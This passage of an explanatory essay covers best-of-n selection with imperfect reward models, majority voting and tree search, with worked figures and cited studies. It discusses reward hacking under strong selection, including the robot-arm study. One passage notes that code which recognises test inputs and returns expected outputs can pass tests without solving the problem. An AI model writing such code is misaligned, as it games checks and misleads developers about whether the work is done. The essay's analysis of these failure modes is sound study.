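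| Higher mean score | Larger spread | Accuracy as attempts increase |
|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts | Correct attempts | Rises towards 100% |
| Wrong attempts | Correct attempts | Falls at first, then rises towards 100% |
| Correct attempts | Wrong attempts | Rises at first, then falls towards 0% |
| Wrong attempts | Wrong attempts | Falls towards 0% |

Khalaf and colleagues describe the same four patterns for graded quality. For best-of-n, the winner's true quality has at most one turning point as n grows if average quality turns at most once as the score rises. Their theorem is too general because it claims this for any relationship between score and quality. Suppose the good attempts are those with scores between the top 10% and the top 0.1%, plus those in the top 0.001%, and all others are worthless. Best-of-n then returns a good attempt about 95% of the time with n = 50, 10% with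 n = 10,000 and almost always with n = 1,000,000.

Even when the correct attempts have the longer tail, extra attempts reduce failures more slowly with an imperfect selector than with a perfect one. With a perfect verifier, the probability of failure is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks exponentially. With an imperfect selector and normal scores, Yano and colleagues find that the probability shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(1 − r²), where r = σc/σw. If r = 1.2, ten times as many attempts cut the failure rate by a factor of about 3, ignoring factors that change more slowly. With a perfect verifier and p = 0.2, increasing n from 5 to 50 cuts the failure rate from 33% to about 0.001%.

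They tested the theory on 2,878 problem-model pairs, with 10,000 attempts at each, using six reward models to score mathematics and coding answers. In the three sets for which they report score statistics, correct answers always had the higher average score, but the scores of wrong answers varied more in 16 of 18 comparisons. On 71% of individual problems, the means and spreads matched the pattern in which accuracy rises and then falls.

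Even so, average accuracy over all problems kept rising. With one reward model, it rose from 33.5% at 32 attempts to 39.5% at 8,192, although it fell from 15.7% to 4.9% on the subset of problems where accuracy declined. On many problems, accuracy may therefore start to fall only after more attempts than a developer would pay for. Real scores also often depart from the normal distribution, so n* is only a rough guide.

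### Answers accepted after many failures

A test suite that accepts or rejects each patch has no scores to rank, but it can accept wrong patches. If an attempt is correct with probability p, and the tests accept every correct patch and a wrong one with probability ε, then the share of accepted patches that are wrong is

(1 − p)ε / (p + (1 − p)ε).

With p = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, 17% of accepted patches are wrong. If the developer picks at random among the accepted patches, her chance of getting a working one is at most 83%, however many attempts she runs. On a harder bug with p = 0.01, 83% of accepted patches are wrong.

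A developer usually doesn't know p, but repeated failures suggest that it is low, as with the misleading bug report. A patch that passes the tests only after many others have failed is therefore more likely to be wrong. The same is true if eight attempts run in parallel and only one passes.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found this effect in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker accepted one, then asked human experts and two language models to review a sample of the accepted solutions. The table shows the share that each reviewer judged to be wrong:

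| Attempts needed | Human experts | DS-R1-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

The better of the two models found only about half as many errors as the experts did, so a developer who adds such a model as a second check will still miss many errors. Some false acceptances are lucky guesses, in which the final answer is right but the reasoning is broken. Rao and colleagues worry about these because developers often train models on accepted solutions. They propose making only two or three attempts per problem and having the model correct its failures.

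### A robot with a faulty simulator

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied best-of-n in a simulated robot arm. Every few steps, the robot's policy proposes n short sequences of movements. A selector predicts the outcome of each in a physics simulator and scores it for safety and progress, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one. The researchers deliberately gave the selector's simulator one of three faults: it placed objects in the wrong positions, made the arm respond too weakly, or made the arm respond too strongly.

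In a group of five human-interaction tasks with an over-responsive simulated arm, the share of runs that finished safely fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75, and safety violations rose from 10% to 18%. The group had only 50 runs at each n, and the researchers chose it after seeing the results. When they increased the number of runs, safe completion still fell, from 77% to 64%. However, the selected actions' predicted scores also fell between n = 30 and n = 75, so this isn't a clear case of worse actions getting higher scores.

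A group of obstacle-avoidance tasks with misjudged positions fits that description better. Between n = 30 and n = 75, the average predicted score rose from 0.182 to 0.202, while the same actions' average score in an accurate simulator fell from 0.023 to 0.022. The safe completion rate fell from 32% to 20%.

Across all 60 tasks and all three faults, extra attempts still helped. Safe completion rose from 43.8% at n = 1 to 47.0% at n = 75, compared with 49.8% when the selector had an accurate simulator. The faults hurt safety more. Violations fell only from 10.3% to 9.1%, but fell to 4.5% with an accurate simulator.

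Rejecting every action that looks unsafe doesn't solve the problem. When positions were misjudged, a filter that did this let through 95 unsafe actions when choosing among five candidates and 161 when choosing among 75. Part of the increase may be due to how the researchers counted, because they left out 268 decisions where the filter rejected all five candidates.

### Ways to limit the damage

Yano and colleagues propose an early-stopping rule that needs only the scores. It fits two normal distributions to the scores so far and assumes the group with the higher mean is correct. It stops if the other group has the larger spread and the number of attempts has passed the estimated n*, but never before 32 attempts.

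With one reward model, accuracy on some problems fell from 19.0% at 32 attempts to 5.7% at 8,192. With up to 8,192 attempts allowed, the rule raised accuracy on these problems to 11.6%, recovering less than half of the loss. Across all problems, it used 32% fewer attempts. But it can stop too soon when wrong answers have a higher mean score and correct answers' scores vary more, which was the case on 1.4% of problems.

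*Soft selection* relies less on the single highest score by picking each attempt with a probability proportional to exp(λ × score). The choice is random at λ = 0 and approaches ordinary best-of-n as λ grows. In the robot study, well-chosen settings raised safe completion at n = 75 from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm was too weak, from 47.8% to 52.2% when it was too strong, and from 44.5% to 45.8% when the selector misjudged positions. The first two results exceed the 49.8% that ordinary best-of-n achieved with an accurate simulator, so protection against scoring errors can't fully explain the gains. No single setting worked best for all three faults.

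A developer who can measure true quality on a sample of attempts can choose n or λ more directly. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune uses such a sample to estimate where true quality peaks. They call this *hedging* because it limits how much the developer relies on high scores. In one experiment, they made the reward model misleading for the top-scoring 5% of responses to a prompt. With about 50 or more attempts, soft selection with a tuned λ gave a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. When a reward model's scores consistently conflicted with true quality, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the scores.

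Best-of-Poisson sets the number of attempts to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. This closely approximates the ideal compromise between scoring high and staying close to the model's usual outputs, with only one number to tune. It can still favour attempts with mistakenly high scores if the average number of attempts is too high.

### What the theorems guarantee

Best-of-n returns any given output at most n times as often as a single attempt produces it. So if a reward model's mean squared error is ε² on ordinary attempts, it is at most nε² on the returned ones, and the typical error is at most ε√n. With n = 100 and scores between 0 and 1, a typical error of 0.05 could grow to 0.5.

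Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, weigh this risk against the benefit of finding better outputs. They compare best-of-n with a better policy that the developer would like to match. The model's *coverage* of that policy depends on a number C, the average ratio of the better policy's probability for an output to the model's, taken over the better policy's outputs. If the better policy always gives one answer that the model gives 1% of the time, C is 100. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of the better policy by at most

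R·C/n + ε√n,

where R is the highest possible reward. The first term shrinks as n grows, because the model is more likely to produce a good output, and the second grows because the selector has more errors to choose from. With the best n, the guaranteed shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3). The lowest shortfall that any method can guarantee is proportional to ε, which is much smaller when the reward model is accurate.

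Huang and colleagues designed a method that reaches this limit. It sets a cutoff from a first batch of scores, then accepts each attempt in a second batch with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. A separate setting, β, limits how much more likely any output can become, so adding attempts can't push the result below a guaranteed floor. However, the best β depends on C and ε, which the developer may not know.

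Sriraman and Block (2026) later argued in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that this analysis makes ordinary best-of-n look worse than it is. Because people often judge open-ended work by comparing two outputs, Sriraman and Block measure success by *win rate*, the probability that the returned output beats a fresh attempt, with ties counting as half. They measure the reward model's error by how often it ranks two ordinary attempts in the wrong order. By these standards, best-of-n with the right n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

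The two results are compatible because the earlier worst cases involve rare outputs with very high rewards, which affect an average much more than a win rate. Someone developing inventions may care most about such outputs, while someone developing a chat assistant may prefer the win rate.

Making too many attempts can still lower the win rate. As a remedy, Sriraman and Block propose choosing at random among the top-scoring 1/M of the attempts. This makes any output at most about M times as likely as in a single attempt, however many attempts the developer makes. In the earlier example with normal scores, a random choice from the top fifth of 1,000 attempts is correct about 74% of the time, compared with 9% for the highest-scoring attempt. The developer still has to choose M, and if the selector is very accurate, she loses some quality by not taking the top attempt.

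### Which kind of variance helps

A faulty selector changes the case for taking risks. In the formula for the winner's true quality, more variation in true quality, q, always raises the expected result, and more variation in scoring error, e, always lowers it. An unusual attempt may increase both, because a reward model tends to be less reliable on outputs unlike its training data.

In the earlier example, the safe essays have a mean quality of 70 and a standard deviation of 5, and the bold ones have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 15. If the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 5 for both methods, the best-scored of ten essays has an average true quality of 75.4 for the safe method and 81.9 for the bold one. If the errors on bold essays have a standard deviation of 25 instead, the bold method's average drops to 71.9. The bold method loses its advantage once the standard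 deviation of the errors on its essays exceeds about 17.

An attempt should take risks where the selector can judge the outcome. A coding agent can try an unusual algorithm if the tests cover what the program has to do. Code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs also raises an attempt's chance of selection, but it doesn't solve the problem. The more attempts the developer runs, the more likely at least one is to pass this way.

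## What changes when the attempts vote?

A developer without a reliable selector can take a majority vote and keep the most common answer. The vote counts only final answers, so two attempts that reach 42 by different methods both count as votes for 42. Voting works for a sum or a multiple-choice question but not for essays, because no two essays are the same and each would get one vote.

Voting can raise accuracy a lot. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Google's older PaLM model solved 56.5% with one attempt and 74.4% with a vote among 40 attempts, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*.

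### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than one person. In his *jury theorem*, a question has two possible answers, and each of n voters (an odd number, to avoid ties) independently chooses the correct one with probability p. If p is above one half, adding voters raises the majority's accuracy towards 100%. If p is below one half, adding voters lowers it towards zero, so a single voter does best.

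If each of 11 independent attempts is right with probability p, the majority is right about 75% of the time at p = 0.6 and about 25% at p = 0.4. With 101 attempts, the figures are about 98% and 2%. A perfect verifier would find a correct answer among 11 attempts more than 99% of the time at either value of p.

When a question has many possible answers, the correct one only needs more votes than each rival. Ousherovitch and Tewari give the example of a correct answer with probability 0.35 whose strongest rival has probability 0.1. In a vote among 100 attempts, the correct answer gets about 35 votes and no rival gets much more than 10, so it almost always wins. If the other 65% of attempts all gave the same wrong answer, the correct one would almost never win. Pass@k is the same in both cases because it depends only on the probability of the correct answer and the number of attempts.

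### What makes a vote useful

With a perfect verifier, an attempt matters only when all the others fail, but in a vote it matters only when the others are split closely enough for one more vote to change the result. This reverses the earlier advice about where to look for a bug.

Suppose again that the bug is in module A with probability 0.6 and in module B with probability 0.4. Three attempts each name a module, and the developer inspects only the one with more votes. If the attempts have no further evidence, they should all name A, which succeeds 60% of the time. Naming A with probability 0.55 is the best policy for three attempts with a verifier, but here it succeeds only 51.5% of the time, because the vote returns only one module even when the attempts name both.

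Voting becomes useful when each attempt gathers its own evidence, because independent mistakes can cancel out. Three attempts that are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 89.6% of the time on a question with two answers. Adding two attempts that guess at random lowers this to 82.4%. Attempts that can only guess should abstain, like the uninformed voters in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's election model. A random guess does less harm when there are thousands of possible answers, because two random guesses rarely match. A guess based on a common misconception is more dangerous, since other attempts may well make it too.

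Rare bold answers are also wasted in a vote. A brilliant solution that appears in 1% of attempts would win only if almost no two of the other attempts agreed.

Different routes of reasoning can still help, because correct reasoning leads to the same answer by any route, while different mistakes often lead to different wrong answers. Varying the answers doesn't help if it takes votes away from the correct one.

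Telling attempts to reason differently may not be enough to produce useful variety. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes an entry in a mathematics competition that gave voters different strategies, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, which didn't help. All attempts shared a fixed time limit, so going from 8 attempts to 32 left less time for each, and one model's score fell from 31 to 26.

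A developer can also let different models vote together. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, estimated that a vote among a very large number of attempts on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition would score 90.0% with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B alone and 73.0% with a smaller Nvidia model alone. A weighted mixture of the two would score 93.3%, a gain of one problem out of 30 over GPT-OSS-20B. In a stricter test, they chose weights on the 2024 competition and applied them to 2025. The mixture matched or beat its best member in 106 of 165 combinations of three models.

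### When attempts share their mistakes

Suppose each question has two possible answers, and an attempt is right 60% of the time on average. On three quarters of questions, each attempt is right with probability 0.7. The rest are misleading, and each attempt is right with probability only 0.3. Given the question, the attempts are independent.

| Attempts | Vote, every question at 60% | Vote, some questions misleading | Perfect verifier, some questions misleading |
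|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 64% | 89% |
| 11 | 75% | 71% | 99.5% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% | Almost 100% |

The vote's accuracy can't exceed 75%, because adding attempts makes the majority more certain to be wrong on the misleading questions. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that the theorem's two assumptions, independent voters and competent voters, are in fundamental tension. The example shows one form of this tension. On any one question the attempts are independent but may not be competent, while averaged over all questions they are competent but not independent. Under some later theorems, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, even very large groups therefore remain fallible.

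*Model Capability Dominates* counts votes with the familiar shortcut for correlated attempts, which treats eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 as 2.6 independent ones. The shortcut is only a rough guide to a vote's accuracy. In the example with misleading questions, the correlation is 0.125, so 101 attempts count as about 7.5. Seven independent votes would be right 71% of the time, but a vote among the 101 attempts is right 75% of the time.

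When a model reasons at length before answering, its attempts may be more likely to share the same mistakes. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning on and off, using 74,944 answers on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. The same was true in all nine comparisons limited to problems that the model got wrong in both modes. A reasoning model can still get more votes right if it makes fewer mistakes, but agreement among its attempts is weaker evidence that they are right.

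### The ceiling on voting

As the number of attempts grows, a vote settles on the model's most common answer to each question. The vote's accuracy on a benchmark therefore approaches the share of questions on which that answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call this share the *modal ceiling*, after the mode, the most common value in a set. Pass@k has no such ceiling, because it keeps rising on every question the model has any chance of solving.

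They measured the gap with 256 attempts by a small Meta model at each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single attempt was correct about 27% of the time. At least one attempt was correct on 88% of the problems, but the vote's accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts. On GSM8K, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem by a larger Meta model, at least one attempt was correct on 100% of the problems and the vote was correct on 87%. Both models are old and small, so the gap may be quite different for current ones, but the argument that voting has a ceiling applies to any model.

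The model was right more than half of the time on only 20% of the competition problems. More than half of the vote's correct answers therefore came from problems where most attempts were wrong but gave different answers from one another.

Accuracy can also rise and then fall as attempts are added. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions are easy, with a success rate of 90%, and half are slightly misleading, with a success rate of 45%. With two possible answers, average accuracy is 67.5% for one attempt, 70% for five and 58% for 101, and it approaches 50% as more are added. The easy questions get nearly all their improvement from the first few votes, while the misleading ones keep losing accuracy slowly. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) cites experiments that found this pattern and traced it to a mix of easy and hard questions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* therefore overstates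 the benefit of voting when it lists steady improvement with more attempts as one of its properties.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that for small models, a vote among 64 attempts was less accurate than a single attempt on most problems in a hard science benchmark. But a vote can lower accuracy on most problems and still raise the average. If a model succeeds 10% of the time on six problems, where its most common answer is wrong, and 60% of the time on four others, its average is 30%. A vote among a very large number of attempts gets the six wrong and the four right, which raises the average to 40%.

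A developer would like to vote only where it helps. The same study tested two warning signs that take little compute to check: agreement among a few attempts and the model's uncertainty about each token. Neither worked, because a model can be consistently and confidently wrong.

### Training a model to win votes

Ordinary training keeps raising the probability of a correct answer even when that answer would already win the vote. Ousherovitch and Tewari instead train the model for the vote itself. If the objective assumes k attempts and treats v votes as enough to win, their reinforcement learning method multiplies the usual training signal by

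k · C(k − 1, v − 1) · p^(v − 1) · (1 − p)^(k − v).

Apart from the factor k, this is the probability that exactly v − 1 of the other k − 1 attempts are correct, so that one more correct vote decides the result. Setting v = 1 gives the weight for pass@k, which depends on the probability that all the others fail. These are the weights for 11 attempts when a win takes six votes:

| Success rate p | Weight for the vote | Weight for pass@11 |
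|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 3.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 2.71 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 1.13 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | Almost 0 |

Training for pass@11 concentrates on tasks the model rarely solves, while training for the vote mostly neglects those and concentrates on tasks where the correct answer is close to the threshold for winning. The formula depends only on how often the model gives the correct answer, so it doesn't directly reward the model for splitting a popular wrong answer's votes among other wrong answers, although that can also win a vote.

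Ousherovitch and Tewari tested the idea on MATH, a set of competition problems, with a model from the French company Mistral. These results come from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given solutions, with a similar weight:

| Training | One attempt | Vote among 16 | Vote among 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.9% | 23.6% | 23.9% |
| For 8 votes | 22.2% | 25.4% | 25.7% |
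| For 16 votes | 22.4% | 25.9% | 26.2% |
| For 64 votes | 21.4% | 24.2% | 24.9% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the best model's lead of 2.3 points over ordinary training could be due to chance. When 64 attempts voted, the model trained for 16 votes did better than the model trained for 64. Ousherovitch and Tewari suggest this happened because training signals for larger votes are noisier, or because they chose a less suitable winning line for the 64-vote model. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, a vote among 16 attempts scored 19.2% after ordinary training and 23.0% after training for four votes, with standard errors of nearly 2 points.

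### Combining votes with scores

Votes and scores fail in different ways. Suppose 100 attempts produce answer A 40 times, the correct answer B 25 times, and 35 other answers once each. A reward model gives one of those 35 the highest score and ranks the 25 attempts with answer B next. A vote returns A, and best-of-n returns that one-off answer. Two methods that combine votes and scores would return B.

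*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) discards rare answers and returns the one with the highest score among those that remain. In the example, a 5% cutoff leaves only A and B, and the method returns B because its score is higher. Di, Ji and colleagues reason that a reward model is trained on few examples of answers the model rarely gives, so its scores for them are less reliable. They prove that with a suitable cutoff, the method's guarantee doesn't weaken as attempts are added, whereas best-of-n can get worse. In the worst case, plain voting can fail however many attempts there are, and so can voting weighted by perfectly accurate scores.

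The cutoff in the proof is three quarters of the correct answer's probability, which a developer usually doesn't know. If she sets the cutoff too high, she discards the correct answer. On problems from the AIME competition, Di and colleagues mostly used a cutoff of 0.5%. Their method beat both voting and best-of-n with at least 200 attempts, while best-of-n tended to do worse as attempts increased.

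*Majority-of-the-Bests* draws many small random subsets from the attempts, takes the highest-scoring answer in each, and then holds a vote among these winners. In the example, B wins about 86% of subsets of ten, because the overrated answer is usually absent from them. The subsets must be much smaller than the whole batch. If each contained 100 draws (with repetition), the overrated answer would appear in 63% of them and win the vote.

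*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method beat best-of-n in 25 of 30 combinations of benchmark, model and reward model. In one of these, on competition mathematics with 128 attempts per problem, best-of-n scored 64.0%, plain voting 66.4%, voting weighted by reward 67.5% and the paper's method 70.0%. The method helps most when the correct answer is the most likely winner of a subset but far from certain to win. If a wrong answer is the most likely winner, best-of-n is better because it may still pick the correct answer by chance. Best-of-n also has an advantage when correct attempts are rare and the reward model is accurate, since a small subset may contain none.

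Weighting votes by the model's own confidence looks less promising. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reports that such methods need fewer attempts. But Althoubi tested 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, and none was significantly more accurate than plain voting after correction for the number of comparisons. The weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time.

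*Adaptive stopping* reduces the number of attempts a vote needs. After each attempt, Komiyama and colleagues' method estimates how likely it is that the leading answer is the one the model would give most often over unlimited attempts, and stops once the evidence is strong enough. Three matching answers may be enough on an easy question, while a close contest gets more attempts. On the same kind of mathematics problems, the method matched a fixed vote among 10 attempts using an average of three, and a fixed vote among 100 using about ten. *PETS* (2026) studies how to divide a fixed total of attempts among many questions. Both methods approximate the result of an unlimited vote, so neither can raise the modal ceiling.

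Komiyama and colleagues also compared ways of selecting an answer from the same batches of five attempts by GPT-OSS-20B at AIME 2025. A random choice was right 76% of the time, three reward models reached about 80%, a language model acting as judge reached 81% to 83%, and a vote reached 85%. A perfect selector would have reached 91%. The vote achieved about three fifths of the possible gain over random choice without any extra model.

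### The same attempt under both rules

The choice between a verifier and a vote changes what an attempt should do, even if the task and the model stay the same.

| | Best-of-n with a perfect verifier | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| When one attempt matters | All the others fail | The others are almost evenly divided |
| An unlikely but promising idea | Try it | Avoid it unless other attempts are likely to reach it too |
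| Only a weak guess | Submit it | Abstain, especially if other attempts may make the same guess |
| Wrong answers | Make no difference | Do less harm if they differ from one another |
| No evidence beyond what all attempts share | Spread over the possibilities | Choose the most probable one |

The same change can help under one rule and hurt under the other, even on a single question. Suppose a higher temperature lowers the probability of the correct answer from 40% to 35%, but also spreads out the wrong answers, so that the most common one falls from 50% to 20%. With a perfect verifier, the change lowers the chance of success for any number of attempts. In a large vote, the correct answer would almost certainly have lost before the change and almost certainly wins after it.

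## How should a branch of a search tree behave?

Independent attempts to fix a bug all start from the beginning, so five of them may each spend time reproducing it. A tree search instead saves partial attempts and continues from the same one several times. A branch that fails can still be useful, because what it finds can change what the next branch tries.

### How tree search works

In a tree search, a coding agent might start by reproducing a bug. The search saves this state as a *node*, which may include the agent's notes and a copy of the program. The model proposes several next actions, such as three possible fixes, and a scorer (often another language model) rates them. The search carries out a promising one and saves the result as a new node. If that line of work goes badly, the search restores an earlier node and tries something else. The search stops when it accepts a solution or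 runs out of budget, and it then commits to one path.

Search methods differ mainly in how they choose the next node. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares four. Breadth-first search explores the tree level by level, and depth-first search follows one path to its end before backing up. A* search picks the node with the lowest estimated total cost, which requires a formula for estimating the remaining cost. Monte Carlo tree search needs no such formula because it learns from trial runs. It moves down the tree to a promising node, adds new actions there, plays one out to a result, and uses that result to update the value of every node on the path.

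### What branches gain and risk by sharing a past

Suppose that reproducing a bug and fixing it each cost $1, and that the two steps succeed with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4. An independent attempt costs $2 and works 20% of the time. The table compares three ways to spend $10:

| Plan | Chance of a working patch |
|---|---|
| Five independent attempts | 67% |
| Repeat the first step until it works, then try fixes from there | 97% |
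| Do the first step once, then try nine fixes from there | 49% |

The second plan does best because it never builds on a failed first step and never repeats a successful one. But it needs a reliable way to tell whether the first step worked. Without one, the search may follow the third plan, in which half the time all nine branches inherit the same mistake. Sharing a misleading bug report limited the earlier attempts in the same way.

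To return to a node, the search must also be able to restore the state at that node. This is easy when the state is a copy of a program, but hard when the agent has since sent an email.

### Average outcome or best outcome

A search has to choose which branch to explore further. Suppose branch A always yields a result worth 6, while branch B yields 0, 2 or 10 with equal probability. Each visit follows a branch to one final result, and the search keeps the best result from all visits.

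| Visits | All to A | All to B | One to A, the rest to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 8.9 | 9.2 |

Branch A always yields 6, while branch B averages 4 however often the search visits it, so a search that ranks branches by average always prefers A. With two visits, though, B's expected best is higher than A's. Visiting each branch once is better still, because B might improve on A's 6. After that, another visit to A adds nothing, while another visit to B has a one-in-three chance of adding 4 if B hasn't yet yielded a 10.

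Besides luck, another reason to look at the best outcome is that the search chooses which action to take next. Suppose one node leads to two possible fixes that work with probabilities 0.9 and 0, and another leads to two that each work with probability 0.6. The first node has the lower average, 0.45, but it is the better node if the search can identify its good fix. Average-based tree search partly corrects for this by visiting the better fix more often, which gives that fix more weight in the average.

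Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *QLASS*, value steps by what the agent could do next. They build trees of an agent's actions in tasks such as online shopping, where it often gets a score only at the end. Each action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action that follows it:

value = reward + γ × highest value among the next actions,

where γ is a discount factor. They train a second model to predict these values, and it then guides the agent at each step.

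To save money while building the trees, Lin and colleagues stop expanding a branch once it ends with a score of zero. A search using the same rule would abandon branch B after its first visit a third of the time.

### Rules for dividing visits

Choosing where to search next resembles a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler repeatedly picks one of several slot machines, or *arms*, with unknown payouts. The usual goal is to maximise the total payout. Monte Carlo tree search often borrows a rule designed for that goal and picks the action with the highest value of

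Q + c·√(ln N / n).

Q is the action's average result so far, n is how many times the search has visited it, N is how many times the search has visited the node above it, and c controls how much the search explores. The second term is large for actions with few visits, so the search occasionally returns to them.

If B's first visit yields 0 and c is 2, this rule gives B a second visit only after almost 10,000 visits to A. With c = 10, B gets its second visit after four visits to A. That would be soon enough here, but in the long run most visits would still go to A, where they can never improve on 6. Ranking branches by their best result so far doesn't help B either, since its best result is also 0. The search needs an estimate of how much additional visits to a branch could improve on the best result so far.

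Cicirello and Smith (2005), in *The Max K-Armed Bandit*, studied the version of the bandit problem in which only the best single payout counts. They wanted to divide restarts among several randomised methods for solving scheduling problems. They found that, under certain assumptions, the arm (here, the method) that looks best should get trials at a rate that grows double exponentially (an exponential of an exponential) relative to the others. In tests on two kinds of scheduling problem, this growth rate beat both faster and slower ones.

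Carpentier and Valko (2026), in *Extreme bandits*, a paper first presented in 2014, developed a method for heavy-tailed payouts. Suppose the chance of a payout above x is roughly C·x^(−α) for large x, with α above 1. A smaller α means a heavier tail. The expected best of n payouts is then approximately

(C·n)^(1/α) · Γ(1 − 1/α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. Their algorithm, ExtremeHunter, estimates C and α for each arm, calculates an optimistic value for the expected best, and picks the arm with the highest one.

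In one experiment, the first of three arms had α = 1.5 and an average reward of 3. The second gave nothing 80% of the time and otherwise drew from a heavier-tailed distribution with α = 1.1, for an average of 2.2. The third had a lower average and a lighter tail than either. By the formula, the best of 10,000 rewards averages about 1,200 for the first arm and 10,500 for the second. A standard average-based rule eventually concentrated on the first arm and did worse than ExtremeHunter. When the arm with the heaviest tail also had the highest average, the standard rule did well and found that arm sooner than ExtremeHunter did.

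ExtremeHunter's guarantee depends on its assumptions about the tail of the payout distribution. *Max K-armed bandit* (2017), a follow-up, cites a proof that when payouts are unbounded, no method can match the best arm without restrictive assumptions. If each visit to a branch can only pass or fail, the branch with the highest success rate is best for any number of visits, as with independent attempts.

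Bandit methods designed to maximize the best single result can also do badly in a tree. *Extreme Value Monte Carlo Tree Search for Classical Planning* (Asai and Wissow, 2026) tested search methods on 772 planning problems, where a program must find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. At each node, a formula estimates how far the node is from the goal. With up to 10,000 estimates per problem, two of these bandit methods solved about 254 and 162 problems, while a simple search that always expanded the node with the lowest estimate solved 538.

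Asai and Wissow attribute part of the failure to the fact that these bandit methods target long tails, while the planning estimates have a limit. Their own method, which uses the highest and lowest estimates below each node, solved 606 problems. Switching from averages to best values raised one older method from 412 problems solved to 459, but it lowered a stronger method, whose exploration rule assumes averages, from 583 to 567. Averages also have a weakness, because a dead end has an infinite estimate. A single dead end after estimates of 3, 5 and 4 makes the average infinite and hides the good options.

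### Pruning can remove the only solution

To save money, many searches *prune*, which means that they permanently drop branches with low scores. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-CF*, illustrate the danger with a puzzle in which the player must combine 4, 7, 8 and 8 by arithmetic to make 24. They imagine a scorer that rates three first moves:

| First move | Numbers left | Score | Can reach 24? |
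|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 8 = 12 | 7, 8, 12 | 82 | No |
| 8 ÷ 4 = 2 | 7, 8, 2 | 80 | No |
| 8 ÷ 8 = 1 | 4, 7, 1 | 76 | Yes, as 4 × (7 − 1) |

A search that keeps the top two moves discards the only solution. Searching the remaining branches more carefully can't recover it, because neither leads to 24.

Qian and colleagues found similar errors in a real scorer. They asked a language model to rate possible next cities in 24 route-planning problems, each with 50 cities, and averaged 16 ratings per option. At steps where the best next city wasn't the nearest one, the best city ranked fifth on average. Keeping the top four options removed it at 64% of these steps, and keeping the top six removed it at 39%. As a result, keeping four options lost the best route in all 24 problems, and keeping six lost it in 23.

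More ratings didn't fix the ranking. Going from one rating to 16 narrowed the average score gap between the best city and the top-rated one from 20.5 points to 12.3, but the best city's average rank stayed at 5.1. Repetition removes random noise, but not a scorer's consistent bias towards nearby cities.

If such a bias can shift any score by up to L points, it can change the gap between two scores by up to 2L. The search should therefore drop an option only when its score is more than 2L below another. But the bias can also hide up to 2L of a real difference, so the search is certain to detect a worse option only if it is more than 4L worse. If L is 5, the true difference must be more than 20 points.

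L is usually unknown, so PAC-CF measures how large a gap the search should tolerate. The developer first runs the search on practice tasks without PAC-CF's pruning rule and uses a verifier to find which options led to a solution. At each step that had such options, she records how far the best-scored of them fell below the top score. She then takes the largest gap from each task. With 99 usable practice tasks, the threshold is the 95th smallest of these gaps. In later searches, PAC-CF drops only options that score below the top score by more than this threshold. A threshold of 6 or more would keep the puzzle's solution in the search.

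For new tasks drawn in the same way as the practice tasks, the method guarantees with at least 95% probability that at least one workable option would survive pruning at every step where the original search had one, provided the original search finds any. This guarantee covers only the original search's path, and pruning may lead the new search to different nodes. The new search can also run out of budget before finishing a workable option it kept.

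In tests with five search methods on puzzles, planning and tool use, PAC-CF's safe pruning reduced requests to the model by 6% to 9% on average. It raised average performance by 1.1 percentage points when each task was limited to 100 requests. At 500 requests the gain was 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

### An agent that chooses its own branches

A single score isn't enough to determine what the search should do at a node, and a node's usefulness may change when another branch finds new evidence. In Meta's *TreeFlex* system, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore let the language model decide where to go next.

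The same model works in two roles. As the planner, it sees the task and a short summary card for each saved node. It picks a node and writes an instruction, such as "test a different fix." The surrounding program restores that node, and the model, in its second role, carries out the instruction without seeing the other branches. The branch ends when the model saves a new node with a card or proposes a solution. The planner can accept the solution or send the work back to any node. Branches run one at a time, so each can use what earlier ones found.

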